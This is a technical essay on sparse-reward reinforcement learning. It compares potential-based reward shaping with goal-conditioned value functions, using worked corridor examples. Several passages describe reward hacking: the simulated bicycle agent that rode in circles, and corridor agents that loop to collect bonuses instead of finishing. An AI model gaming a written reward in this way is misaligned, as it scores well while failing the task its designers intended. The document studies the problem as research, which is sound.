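# Reward shaping and goal generalisation in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

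## Sparse rewards, value functions and two sources of help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number the task's designer assigns according to what the agent does. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and robots that open doors, but it works badly when reward is rare. Many tasks have an obvious reward only at the end, when the agent succeeds, so an agent that never succeeds by chance never learns.

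Reward shaping and goal generalisation are two remedies for sparse rewards. In reward shaping, the designer adds a graded signal of progress towards the one goal that matters. In goal generalisation, the designer trains a neural network on many goals, some of them easy, and relies on it to act competently on goals it has not yet reached. The two methods require different things from the designer and fail in different ways, although there is a case that they are fundamentally the same.

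### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then returns a new state s′ and a reward r. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out.

The running example is a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts in cell 0, and the goal is cell 5. The agent can step left or right, but a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

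The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and in the corridor it is 0.9. A reward of 1 on the next step therefore counts as 1, and the same reward on the fifth step counts as 0.9⁴, or 0.6561. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, illustrates the effect of γ using a column of three cells with a goal at the bottom. With γ = 0, only the move straight into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, going up from the middle cell is worth as much as going down, because the agent can still turn round and reach the goal later. The shortest route has the highest value when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

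A value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. Its close relative Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and in the corridor that policy is simply to keep stepping right. Its values, written V*, are these:

| Cell | Steps to the goal | Optimal value V* |
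|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.6561 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Cell 5 has value 0 because the episode is over and no more reward can follow. The other values encode each cell's distance from the goal. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) makes the same observation about goal-reaching tasks in general: when success gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the size of V*(s) captures the fewest steps from s to the goal. An agent that has the right-hand column doesn't need a map of the corridor. It can step into the neighbouring cell with the higher value, or into the goal when the goal is adjacent.

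How does an agent come by these numbers? The Bellman equation, the central identity of the subject, ties the value of each state to the values of the states that come after it. Where actions have certain outcomes, as in the corridor, it reads

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r + γV*(s′) ].

For cell 3, a step right gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a step left gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the value is 0.9. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, turns the equation into an update that the agent applies after every step:

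Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ].

The learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Suppose η is 1, every estimate starts at 0 and the agent walks straight to the goal in each episode. At the end of the first episode, Q(4, right) becomes 1 and nothing else changes. In the second, the step from cell 3 leads to a cell whose value is now 1, so Q(3, right) becomes 0.9. In the third, Q(2, right) becomes 0.81, and by the end of the fifth, Q(0, right) is also above 0. Murphy's column of cells fills in the same way, with 1, then 0.9, then 0.81.

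Q-learning is an off-policy method. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that on-policy learning estimates values for the agent's current behaviour, while off-policy learning estimates them for the best policy, whatever behaviour produced the data. An off-policy learner can therefore use experience from an older version of itself, a human demonstrator, or an agent that was pursuing a different goal.

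A replay buffer makes such reuse practical. It stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′), and the learner updates on random batches drawn from it. Each transition can then be used many times, and the network no longer trains on long runs of nearly identical transitions.

The corridor needs a table of only ten entries, one for each action in cells 0 to 4. A robot arm has far too many states for a table, so researchers instead use a function approximator, a function with adjustable parameters that estimates values or actions for inputs it has not seen. Here it is a neural network. As *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) explains, the network learns the value of states that the agent has observed and generalises to similar states that it has not. A table cannot generalise in this way, because correcting its entry for cell 3 leaves the entry for cell 2 unchanged.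 In a network, the two estimates share parameters and tend to change together. However, learning with a network is less stable. Q-learning with a table provably converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. With a network, the estimates can diverge to infinity, which Murphy attributes to the combination of function approximation, off-policy data, and targets that the learner builds from its own estimates.

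### When the reward never comes

A reward is sparse when it is the same at every step except when the agent achieves the task. The corridor's reward is sparse. Until the agent first reaches cell 5, every transition in the buffer has a reward of 0. If the estimates start at 0, the bracket in the Q-learning update is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so they stay at 0 however many times the learner goes through the buffer and however large its network is. All actions then have the same estimated value, so the agent keeps wandering.

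Meanwhile, the agent has collected a lot of experience. For example, its buffer records that a step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. But this transition doesn't help the agent learn a value function for the single goal "reach cell 5" until some value has propagated to cell 3.

In a corridor this short, an agent can reach the goal by luck. If it steps left or right at random, it takes 30 steps on average to get from cell 0 to cell 5. If the goal were 100 cells away, the average would be 10,100 steps, which a computer can still run quickly. Random stepping works here because the agent can undo a wrong step by stepping back. With a limit of five steps per episode, it would need to take five steps to the right in a row, and its chance of reaching the goal would fall to 1 in 32.

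In harder problems, the number of episodes a random policy needs to find the reward can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, analyse a chain of N states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode. A random policy reaches the far end with probability 2^−(N−1), so the expected number of failed episodes before the first success is 2^(N−1) − 1. That is 31 failures for a chain of six states, more than a million for 21 states and more than a trillion for 41. For tasks with A actions and T steps, *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives an example in which a random policy's chance of reaching the goal, after some first action, is 1/A^(T−1).

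An agent can fail to learn even a simple task if it never has a first success to learn from. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI (2017) gave an agent a row of n bits and a target row, both drawn at random. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the rows match. Flipping each wrong bit once solves the task in at most n steps. But the number of possible rows doubles with every extra bit, and the researchers estimate that beyond about 40 bits a standard learner will never see any reward other than −1. In their experiment, a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer, solved the task only for rows of up to 13 bits.

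The difficulty of a sparse-reward task depends on how likely the agent is to stumble on the reward, which depends on the task's layout as well as on how many transitions are rewarded. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density as the share of possible transitions that give more than the base reward. The corridor's density is 1 in 10. They took a small map with 101 transitions, three of which led to the goal, and disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones. Although this raised the density slightly, random exploration reached the exit less often.

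Networks can also make a task easier than the arithmetic suggests. When Moerland and colleagues made the same action correct in every state of their chain, a learner that usually took its best-looking action and occasionally a random one could solve the chain, although the exponential formula suggested that it should not. They attribute this to the network's tendency to generalise. A network readily outputs the same action everywhere, which was correct here. The same action is also correct everywhere in the corridor, so although the corridor is useful for working out sums by hand, it is poor evidence about how hard real tasks are.

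### Changing the reward or changing the goal

Shaping changes the reward for one task. In the corridor, the designer might give the agent a small reward for each step to the right and a penalty for each step to the left. The goal is still cell 5 and the agent still trains on that goal alone, but now the reward for its first step depends on the direction it moves. For the bit-flipping problem, Andrychowicz and colleagues mention the natural choice, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the current row and the target. All the extra information comes from the designer, who has to know how to recognise progress. In one restricted form, potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number to each state and the agent receives the discounted change in that number as extra reward.

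Goal generalisation keeps the reward binary. Each goal g has a goal test, a function of the state that returns 1 if the agent has achieved g and 0 if it has not. The policy takes both the state and the goal as inputs, and the agent trains on many goals from the goal space, the set of goals that a designer can give it. Some of these goals are easy. A random walk from cell 0 reaches cell 1 in 2 steps on average and cell 2 in 6, so an agent with those goals soon has successes to learn from.

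Whether nearby goals help with cell 5 depends on what the goals have in common. In the corridor, the optimal value for any goal g to the right of the agent's cell s is 0.9^(g−s−1), which depends only on the gap between them. Cell 2 with goal 3 therefore has the same value as cell 4 with goal 5. A network that had learned this pattern from nearby goals could produce the right values for goal 5 before the agent had ever been there. Universal value function approximators and relabelling both aim to use this kind of generalisation. The former are single networks that estimate values for every state and goal, while relabelling stores a failed attempt again as if the place where the agent ended up had been the goal.

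The corridor stays the same, and only the destination changes. Murphy distinguishes this multi-goal learning from multi-task learning, in which the tasks may also differ in how the environment responds to actions.

A designer can combine reward shaping with goal generalisation. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022), a survey of agents that take goals as inputs, describes rewards equal to minus the distance to the agent's current goal. Shaping and goal generalisation are therefore better seen as two possible sources of the missing information than as two kinds of agent. Shaping supplies a designer's idea of progress towards the current goal, while goal generalisation draws on experience with other goals.

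Both sources of help differ from novelty bonuses, which reward the agent for observations it has rarely encountered. One bonus that *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines is 1/√(n+1) for an observation that has already occurred n times. Such a bonus spreads the agent's visits more widely but contains no information about which unfamiliar states are nearer the goal.

### Three positions and four questions

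Designers usually know something about the task, and advocates of shaping want to use that knowledge. For example, a designer may know that a gripper has to touch a block before lifting it. Making the agent discover this by accident seems wasteful, and potential-based shaping lets the designer add the hint to the reward without changing which policies are optimal.

Advocates of goal generalisation trust the designer less. They argue that a goal test is easier to get right than a measure of progress, and that an agent that can already reach many places has learned how its world works and can reuse that knowledge.

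Shaping and goal generalisation can also be seen as two ways to guess the value function before the reward has had time to travel back. On this view, the two camps disagree about where the guess should come from, which matters less than how good it is. In the corridor, the optimal values rise steadily from 0.6561 to 1 as the agent nears the goal, which is what a designer would want from a measure of progress. A network trained on many goals estimates values of this kind.

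These positions part on four questions:

- Which approach learns better, in the sense of needing less experience and succeeding more often at the end? Shaping ought to have the advantage where good measures of progress exist. Goal generalisation ought to have it where the obvious measure leads into a dead end.
- Can a network reach goals that were absent from its training? Goal generalisation stands or falls on this. So does any shaping signal that comes from a learned value function, while a formula that a designer wrote by hand does not depend on it.
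- What does each approach need before it can start on a new task? A shaped reward may need fresh thought every time. A policy that takes goals as inputs needs a goal space that contains the new task, and a great deal of earlier practice.
- Does the agent end up pursuing the task that its designer specified? Extra reward terms give it more opportunities for reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the written reward without doing what the designer wanted. A correct goal test removes those terms, but leaves room for goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations although its training reward was correct.

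## The case for shaping the reward

A reward defines the task and provides the only feedback the agent learns from. A sparse reward usually defines the task well but provides poor feedback. Advocates of shaping want to keep the task definition and improve the feedback, using the designer's hints about what progress looks like.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, ask why practitioners so often prefer shaped rewards to the systematic exploration methods that theorists recommend. They suggest that even the best general-purpose exploration has to visit every state at least once in the worst case, because it has no information about where the reward is. In a large task, that takes too long. The designers of some of the biggest reinforcement learning systems, including OpenAI's Dota 2 player, therefore wrote much of the reward by hand.

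### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known failure of shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

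The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. An agent that walks straight to cell 5 collects five bonuses and the task reward:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 + 0.6561 ≈ 4.75.

An agent that goes back and forth between cells 0 and 1 collects a bonus on every second step, for ever:

1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

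The agent gets a higher return by never finishing, even when it is next to the goal. Entering the goal from cell 4 gives the bonus and the task reward, 2 in total, and ends the episode. Turning back gives no immediate reward but leads to another endless loop, for a return of 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.74. A better learning algorithm would only find the loop sooner, because the best policy under this reward is to walk to cell 4 and then move back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, for a return of about 6.55.

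### Potential-based shaping

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for steps back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how much to charge. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. For a step from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of the task reward,

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

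To see what this does to the agent's return, take any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the shaping rewards, discounted in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last terms remain. If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks to 0, and so does the last term, provided that the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, which also removes the last term. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

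Every policy's return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount. A policy that was better than another before shaping is still better afterwards, by the same margin, so the optimal policies stay optimal and the nearly optimal ones stay nearly optimal. This is policy invariance. The argument works from any starting state, which gives two identities for the shaped task:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

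In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the number of steps to the goal. With γ = 0.9 the shaping rewards are:

| Cell | Potential Φ | Shaping reward for a step right | Shaping reward for a step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 1.4 | 0.5 (the agent stays in cell 0) |
| 1 | −4 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

Walking to the goal now earns 1.4 + 1.17 + 0.972 + 0.8019 + 0.6561 = 5 in shaping rewards, plus the task reward of 0.6561. Looping between cells 0 and 1 earns 1.4 − 0.45 = 0.95 per circuit, which comes to a discounted total of 0.95/0.19 = 5 if repeated forever. Walking to the goal therefore earns 0.6561 more than looping, the same margin as in the original task.

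The theorem on potential-based shaping guarantees that an agent can't gain an advantage over other policies by looping. As Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, this is weaker than the common summary that loops earn nothing. The steps in a loop can earn reward, and in the corridor even a whole circuit does.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward that is safe for a designer who knows nothing about the task's transitions and rewards. Any other change can make a suboptimal policy look best in some tasks, though it may be harmless in others. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for each step right, with no charge for steps left, is not potential-based, yet walking to the goal is still optimal. From cell 4, entering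 the goal is worth 1.1 and the endless loop only 0.47. But if the task reward were 0.3 instead of 1, entering the goal would be worth 0.4, less than the loop.

Researchers have since studied some reward transformations outside this form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of one given task. Bahrpeyma also reviews methods for making exploration bonuses safe, one of which subtracts every bonus again before the episode ends.

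### Why the last potential must be zero

The proof requires a potential of 0 wherever an episode ends, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer subtracts 2 from every potential in the corridor, including the goal's. The differences between cells stay the same, but the agent is again better off if it never finishes. An agent that loops for ever earns −Φ(0) = 7. One that walks to the goal earns 7 + 0.6561 plus the leftover term γ⁵Φ(5) = 0.59 × (−2) = −1.18, for a total of 6.48. If the designer leaves the goal's potential at 0 and lowers only the others, walking to the goal earns 7.66 and looping earns 7.

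Raising the potential of a final state causes the opposite problem. If a pit near the goal has a high potential and falling into it ends the episode, the agent can fall in and keep the reward from that potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each transition normally subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but at the end of an episode there is no next transition to do this. They apply the rule to time limits as well, so the last state's potential also has to be 0 when training cuts an attempt short. When the potential comes from a learned model, designers have to impose this condition explicitly because learning doesn't guarantee it. The condition also applies to potentials from a vision-language model, as in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model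 Guidance* (2026).

### The ideal potential

Any potential preserves the optimal policy, but Ng and colleagues' theory suggests that the optimal value function, Φ = V*, helps learning most. By the identity above, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is then V*(s) − V*(s) = 0, so the agent only needs to learn the immediate shaped rewards.

In the corridor the potentials are then 0.6561, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with 0 for the goal. A step right from cell 1 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0. Every other step right also earns 0, including the last, where the task reward of 1 cancels the loss of potential. Every step left earns between −0.19 and −0.07. The agent can now recognise a wrong step from a single reward. Laud and DeJong, whose 2003 analysis Bahrpeyma summarises, call the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward the reward horizon, which shaping reduces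 here from five to one.

A Q-learner whose estimates all start at 0, and which always takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random, never repeats a wrong step, because trying it once lowers its estimate below 0. It can take at most five wrong steps and has to walk back after four of them, so it reaches the goal within 14 steps. In a corridor of 100 steps, the limit would be 299, whereas random stepping would take 10,100 on average.

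A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of V*, which could come from a value function learned on other tasks. Klassen's slides describe the estimates that Ng and colleagues tested. One task was a grid in which each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the grid distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the failed moves. They also tried half that potential, a deliberately poorer estimate. In a harder grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Ng and colleagues report that potentials like these can cut learning time substantially.

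### Shaping as a head start

Shaping with a potential speeds up learning even though it leaves every comparison between policies unchanged. Wiewiora (2003) explained why for tabular Q-learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, which shows that shaping has the same effect as starting from different Q-value estimates.

Take two learners. Learner A starts with estimates Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaping reward. Learner B starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same experience, each update changes both tables by the same amount. The proof is by induction. Suppose the claim has held so far, so that every entry in B's table equals A's entry plus Φ(s). When the next transition arrives, the bracket in B's update is

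r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)],

where Q stands for A's estimates. Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can move outside the maximum:

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

This equals the bracketed term in A's update, including the shaping reward, so the two learners' updates match. Since the claim holds at the start, it holds after every update. The proof also needs the terminal condition. Both learners count the value after the end of an episode as 0, so their updates on the last step match only if the final potential is 0.

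For example, suppose Φ is minus the distance, Q₀ is 0 and the learning rate is 1. When A first steps right from cell 0, its estimate for that action rises from 0 to 1.4, while B's rises from −5 to 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, also an increase of 1.4. The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions using only the differences between a state's estimates, because adding the same Φ(s) to all of those estimates leaves the differences unchanged. This covers the greedy rule, the rule that occasionally substitutes a random action, and the softmax rule, which favours higher estimates without always taking the highest.

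An agent whose estimates start at 0 learns nothing before its first success. The equivalence means that shaping makes it behave as if value had already spread through the state space. Wiewiora concluded that someone using a table should initialise the table with the potentials instead of adding shaping rewards. A network has no entries to fill in, and adding a term to its reward is easier than setting its initial output for every state. But the equivalence is no longer exact for a network, as Bahrpeyma warns, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

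Wiewiora also concluded that shaping with a bad potential amounts to starting with bad estimates. If the estimates start too low, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. That time stays polynomial if the estimates start too high and actions have deterministic outcomes, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates have not yet been lowered by experience.

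### How much experience shaping can save

Until recently, most theory about shaping concerned its safety. Gupta and colleagues set out to prove that it also helps. They assume a finite set of states and actions, and episodes of H steps in which no state can occur at two different steps. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. The agent also receives Ṽ(s), a rough estimate of the optimal value function V*(s). The estimate can be wrong, as long as V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state for some factor β ≥ 1.

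Their algorithm modifies UCBVI, a standard method that estimates the transition probabilities and adds an exploration bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The hint scales this bonus, so the agent spends less effort exploring states of little value. It also caps the agent's estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s). If even this optimistic cap puts an action at least some margin Δ below the best achievable value, the agent stops taking that action once it has tried it often enough. It also stops visiting any state that it could reach only through such actions.

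Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total return that the agent loses over T episodes compared with an optimal policy. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

regret ≤ H β Ṽ_max √(S_remain · A · T) + a term that grows only with the logarithm of T.

Here A is the number of actions, Ṽ_max is the largest value of the hint, and S_remain is the number of states the agent can reach without taking a ruled-out action. The corresponding bound for the standard algorithm replaces HβṼ_max with H² and S_remain with the total number of states. The bound with the hint is therefore much smaller when the hint is accurate and eliminates whole regions of states. The second term grows as Δ shrinks, so actions that are only slightly worse than the best are harder to rule out.

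Experiments in simulated mazes supported this. In a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and one half was irrelevant, the hint helped a great deal. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way anyway. Capping the values usually helped more than scaling the bonuses, and doing both worked best. Hints with β of 1.2 or 1.5 did about equally well, but very inaccurate ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal. However, Gupta and colleagues made each hint by multiplying the true V* by random factors, so the experiments show how much an approximately correct hint helps, but not how often designers have one.

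Ng and colleagues proposed adding the hint to the reward as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the theorem also differs in covering a procedure that does not do this. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) has a more direct result for shaping of that form. A classic regret bound depends on the task's diameter, which measures how long it takes to travel between states and does not reflect how informative the rewards are. The paper replaces the diameter with the maximum expected hitting cost, which does depend on the rewards, and shows that potential-based shaping can change this cost and therefore the regret bound.

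Later work has tried to learn the hint from data. *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Reboul and Halconruy, 2025) computes separate lower and upper bounds on the optimal values from a batch of recorded episodes, then gives the learning agent only these bounds. Its regret bound depends on how far apart the two bounds are and on how widely they range over the states. In small simulated tasks, the method had much lower regret than UCBVI and Gupta and colleagues' version. However, it requires that whoever produced the recordings had some chance of visiting every state, which is a demanding assumption. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) derives potentials from recordings in which unrecorded factors may have influenced the behaviour, and bounds the regret of an agent that learns with those potentials.

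Shaping also helps more when its information is available early. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses an agent that learns its own shaping signal from its successes, in a task whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. When both are 20, learning from the task reward alone takes more than a million steps on average. With the learned shaping signal added, it still takes at least 524,288, because the signal is useless until the first success. With only an exploration bonus added, it takes 840, and with both the bonus and the shaping signal, it takes at most 42. A designer's potential has the advantage of being available from the first step.

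All these proofs concern small tasks or simple algorithms, and the evidence for deep networks is empirical. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* measures a task's difficulty by, roughly, how far ahead an agent must plan before random play reveals which action is best. It reports that this measure accurately predicted how potential-based shaping changed the amount of experience needed by two widely used algorithms, deep Q-networks and PPO (which adjusts a policy directly in small steps). This supports the idea that a good potential works by reducing how far ahead an agent has to look.

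### Distance rewards and walls

Critics of shaping reply that designers' ideas of progress are often wrong. The most common measure of progress is distance to the goal, and *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) shows how it fails. The agent received a reward of 1 if it ended an attempt at the goal, and otherwise a penalty equal to its final distance from the goal. In a maze where the agent moved a point around walls, PPO learned to enter a corridor that brought the point closer to the goal, but never found the way through. PPO also failed to steer a simulated four-legged robot around a U-shaped maze, where the robot had to move away from the goal before reaching it.

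An agent rewarded for getting closer to its target can get stuck even when no obstacle forces it to move away first. In another task, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels and switched them on or off to match a target picture. It could finish without ever making the picture less like the target. But early in training the agent acted almost at random, and switching on a random pixel usually made the picture worse, so it soon learned never to change any pixels. In a similar construction task in Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

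Potential-based shaping would answer part of this objection. Trott and colleagues' reward is equivalent to undiscounted shaping with minus the distance to the goal as the potential, except that the potential is not set to 0 when time runs out. An attempt that ends against the wall therefore receives more reward than one that ends halfway round the detour. If the final potential were 0, all failed attempts from the same starting point would receive the same total reward.

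The rewards for individual steps would still favour the wrong action. If the corridor is folded into a U, with cells 0, 1 and 2 in one row and cells 3, 4 and 5 beneath them in reverse order, only a wall separates the start from the goal. A designer who ignores the wall would set the distances to the goal from cells 0 through 5 at 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first correct step then earns −0.8, while bumping into the wall earns 0.1. Reaching the goal is still the best policy, with a return of 1.66 compared with 1 for standing at the wall for ever, but the agent will discover this only if it keeps taking steps despite low immediate rewards.

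Trott and colleagues' remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs the policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. Each attempt gets more reward the further it ends from the other's endpoint, which makes dead ends that the policy often reaches less rewarding. The update usually excludes the attempt that ended closer to the goal unless that attempt succeeded. With Sibling Rivalry, the agent found the goal in all five runs on both mazes. Once the agent can reach the goal, the reward converges to the original sparse one. The experimenter must be able to repeat the same start and goal, and in the longest U-shaped mazes the method worked only with careful tuning of the threshold for including the closer attempt.

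### An invariant reward and a stuck learner

A deeper objection is that policy invariance preserves the optimal policy, but training stops after a finite time with whatever policy the learner has reached. This matters even in the straight corridor with minus the distance as its potential. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the agent first moves left, into the wall. It stays in place and earns 0.5. The estimate for moving left is now higher than the 0 for moving right, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will bump into the wall forever. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this agent has started from values of −5 to −1, far below the true ones, which is the pessimistic start he warned about.

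Müller and Kudenko analyse this problem in general. On the first update, an action's estimate rises only if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ) times the initial estimate, so a potential that guides a learner can mislead it if the initial estimates are different. They tested this on a 25-by-25 grid using the ideal potential, V*. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal when its estimates started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or −1.

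Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which leaves the designer's ranking of the non-final states unchanged. In the corridor, adding 5 gives cells 0 to 4 potentials of 0 to 4. Bumping into the wall then earns nothing, steps right from cells 0 to 3 earn between 0.6 and 0.9, and every other step left earns a penalty. But entering the goal now earns 1 − 4 = −3. The agent reaches cell 4 quickly, but after its first success it will prefer for a while to turn back. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge this drawback. In tasks like the corridor, with estimates that start at 0, their conditions require potentials between 0 and 1. V* just about fits that range, but a count of steps does not.

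Shaping can also penalise slow progress. If γ is 0.99 and potentials are positive, a step in the right direction earns a negative shaping reward when it raises the potential by less than about 1%. Robots that make many small movements will often take such steps.

Neural networks complicate shaping further. A designer may want to improve the potential during training, and the proof still holds if each transition uses the first state's potential when the agent left it and the next state's potential when the agent arrived. Bahrpeyma explains how a replay buffer can break this condition. If the learner recomputes the arrival potential of an old transition but keeps the stored departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both restores the cancellation, but the network then has to fit rewards that keep changing, and the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee how well it will do so.

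Some knowledge is also hard to express as a potential. Advice such as "go right or down" rates actions rather than states. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) examined a published method that turned any such advice into a learned potential and was supposed to preserve the optimal policy. They found a flaw in its proof and showed that bad advice could leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, reducing the bias to zero as training proceeds.

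Gupta and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly write rewards that could change the optimal policy, relying on careful tuning to prevent it. Potential-based shaping therefore solves the bicycle problem in principle, but most shaped rewards in use lack its guarantee that the optimal policy will stay the same.

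## The case for generalising from one goal to another

A designer who shapes a reward has to grade the agent's progress at every step. Advocates of goal generalisation think this is usually unnecessary, because an attempt that fails at one goal has succeeded at another. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard learner learns little from the shot except that it didn't score. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. A learner that can use this fact can learn from every shot, without anyone having to decide how much a near miss is worth.

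In one case, designers had to weight five fairly complicated cost terms to train a robot to stack one brick on another. An agent that learns from yes-or-no goal tests instead needs a network that accepts any goal as an input, and successes to train it on.

### One value function for every goal

The universal value function approximator, or UVFA, is such a network. Schaul and colleagues give each goal its own reward and discount. In the simplest case, goals are states. For a goal g, the reward is 1 for a step that enters g and 0 for any other step. The discount is the usual γ everywhere except at g, where it is 0, so nothing that happens after the agent reaches g counts towards that goal. In the corridor, an agent walking to cell 5 passes through cell 3, and for goal 3 the episode ends there, even though the agent walks on. A single walk therefore contains a complete attempt at every cell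 along the way.

An earlier system called Horde learned a separate value function for each goal from one shared stream of experience. It needed more computation as the number of goals grew, and it could not use what it learned about one goal to help learn another. A UVFA replaces these functions with one network, V(s,g), or Q(s,a,g) when the agent has to compare actions.

Schaul and colleagues describe two designs for the network. The concatenated design feeds the state and the goal to an ordinary network as one input. The two-stream design uses one sub-network to turn the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and another to turn the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). A simple function combines the two lists, usually the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. When goals are also states, the two sub-networks can share their first layers, so that features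 learned for a cell as a starting point also help when that cell is the destination. Schaul and colleagues found that the two-stream design worked better.

The corridor shows why a value might split in this way. For any goal to the right of the agent,

V(s,g) = 0.9^(g−s−1) = 0.9^(−s) × 0.9^(g−1).

The first factor depends only on the state and the second only on the goal, so φ and ψ need just one number each. Larger tasks need more numbers, but often not many more. In small grid worlds, a few numbers per state and goal were enough for near-optimal behaviour, although adding more kept improving the accuracy of the value estimates.

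This structure also suggests a way to train the network when the learner already has values for many pairs of states and goals. The learner arranges these values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. It then factorises the table by finding a short list of numbers for each row and each column, so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list reproduces the known entry for that pair. Finally, it trains one sub-network to output each state's list and the other to output each goal's list. On a grid of two rooms, this method was about ten times as fast as training the whole network on the values directly.

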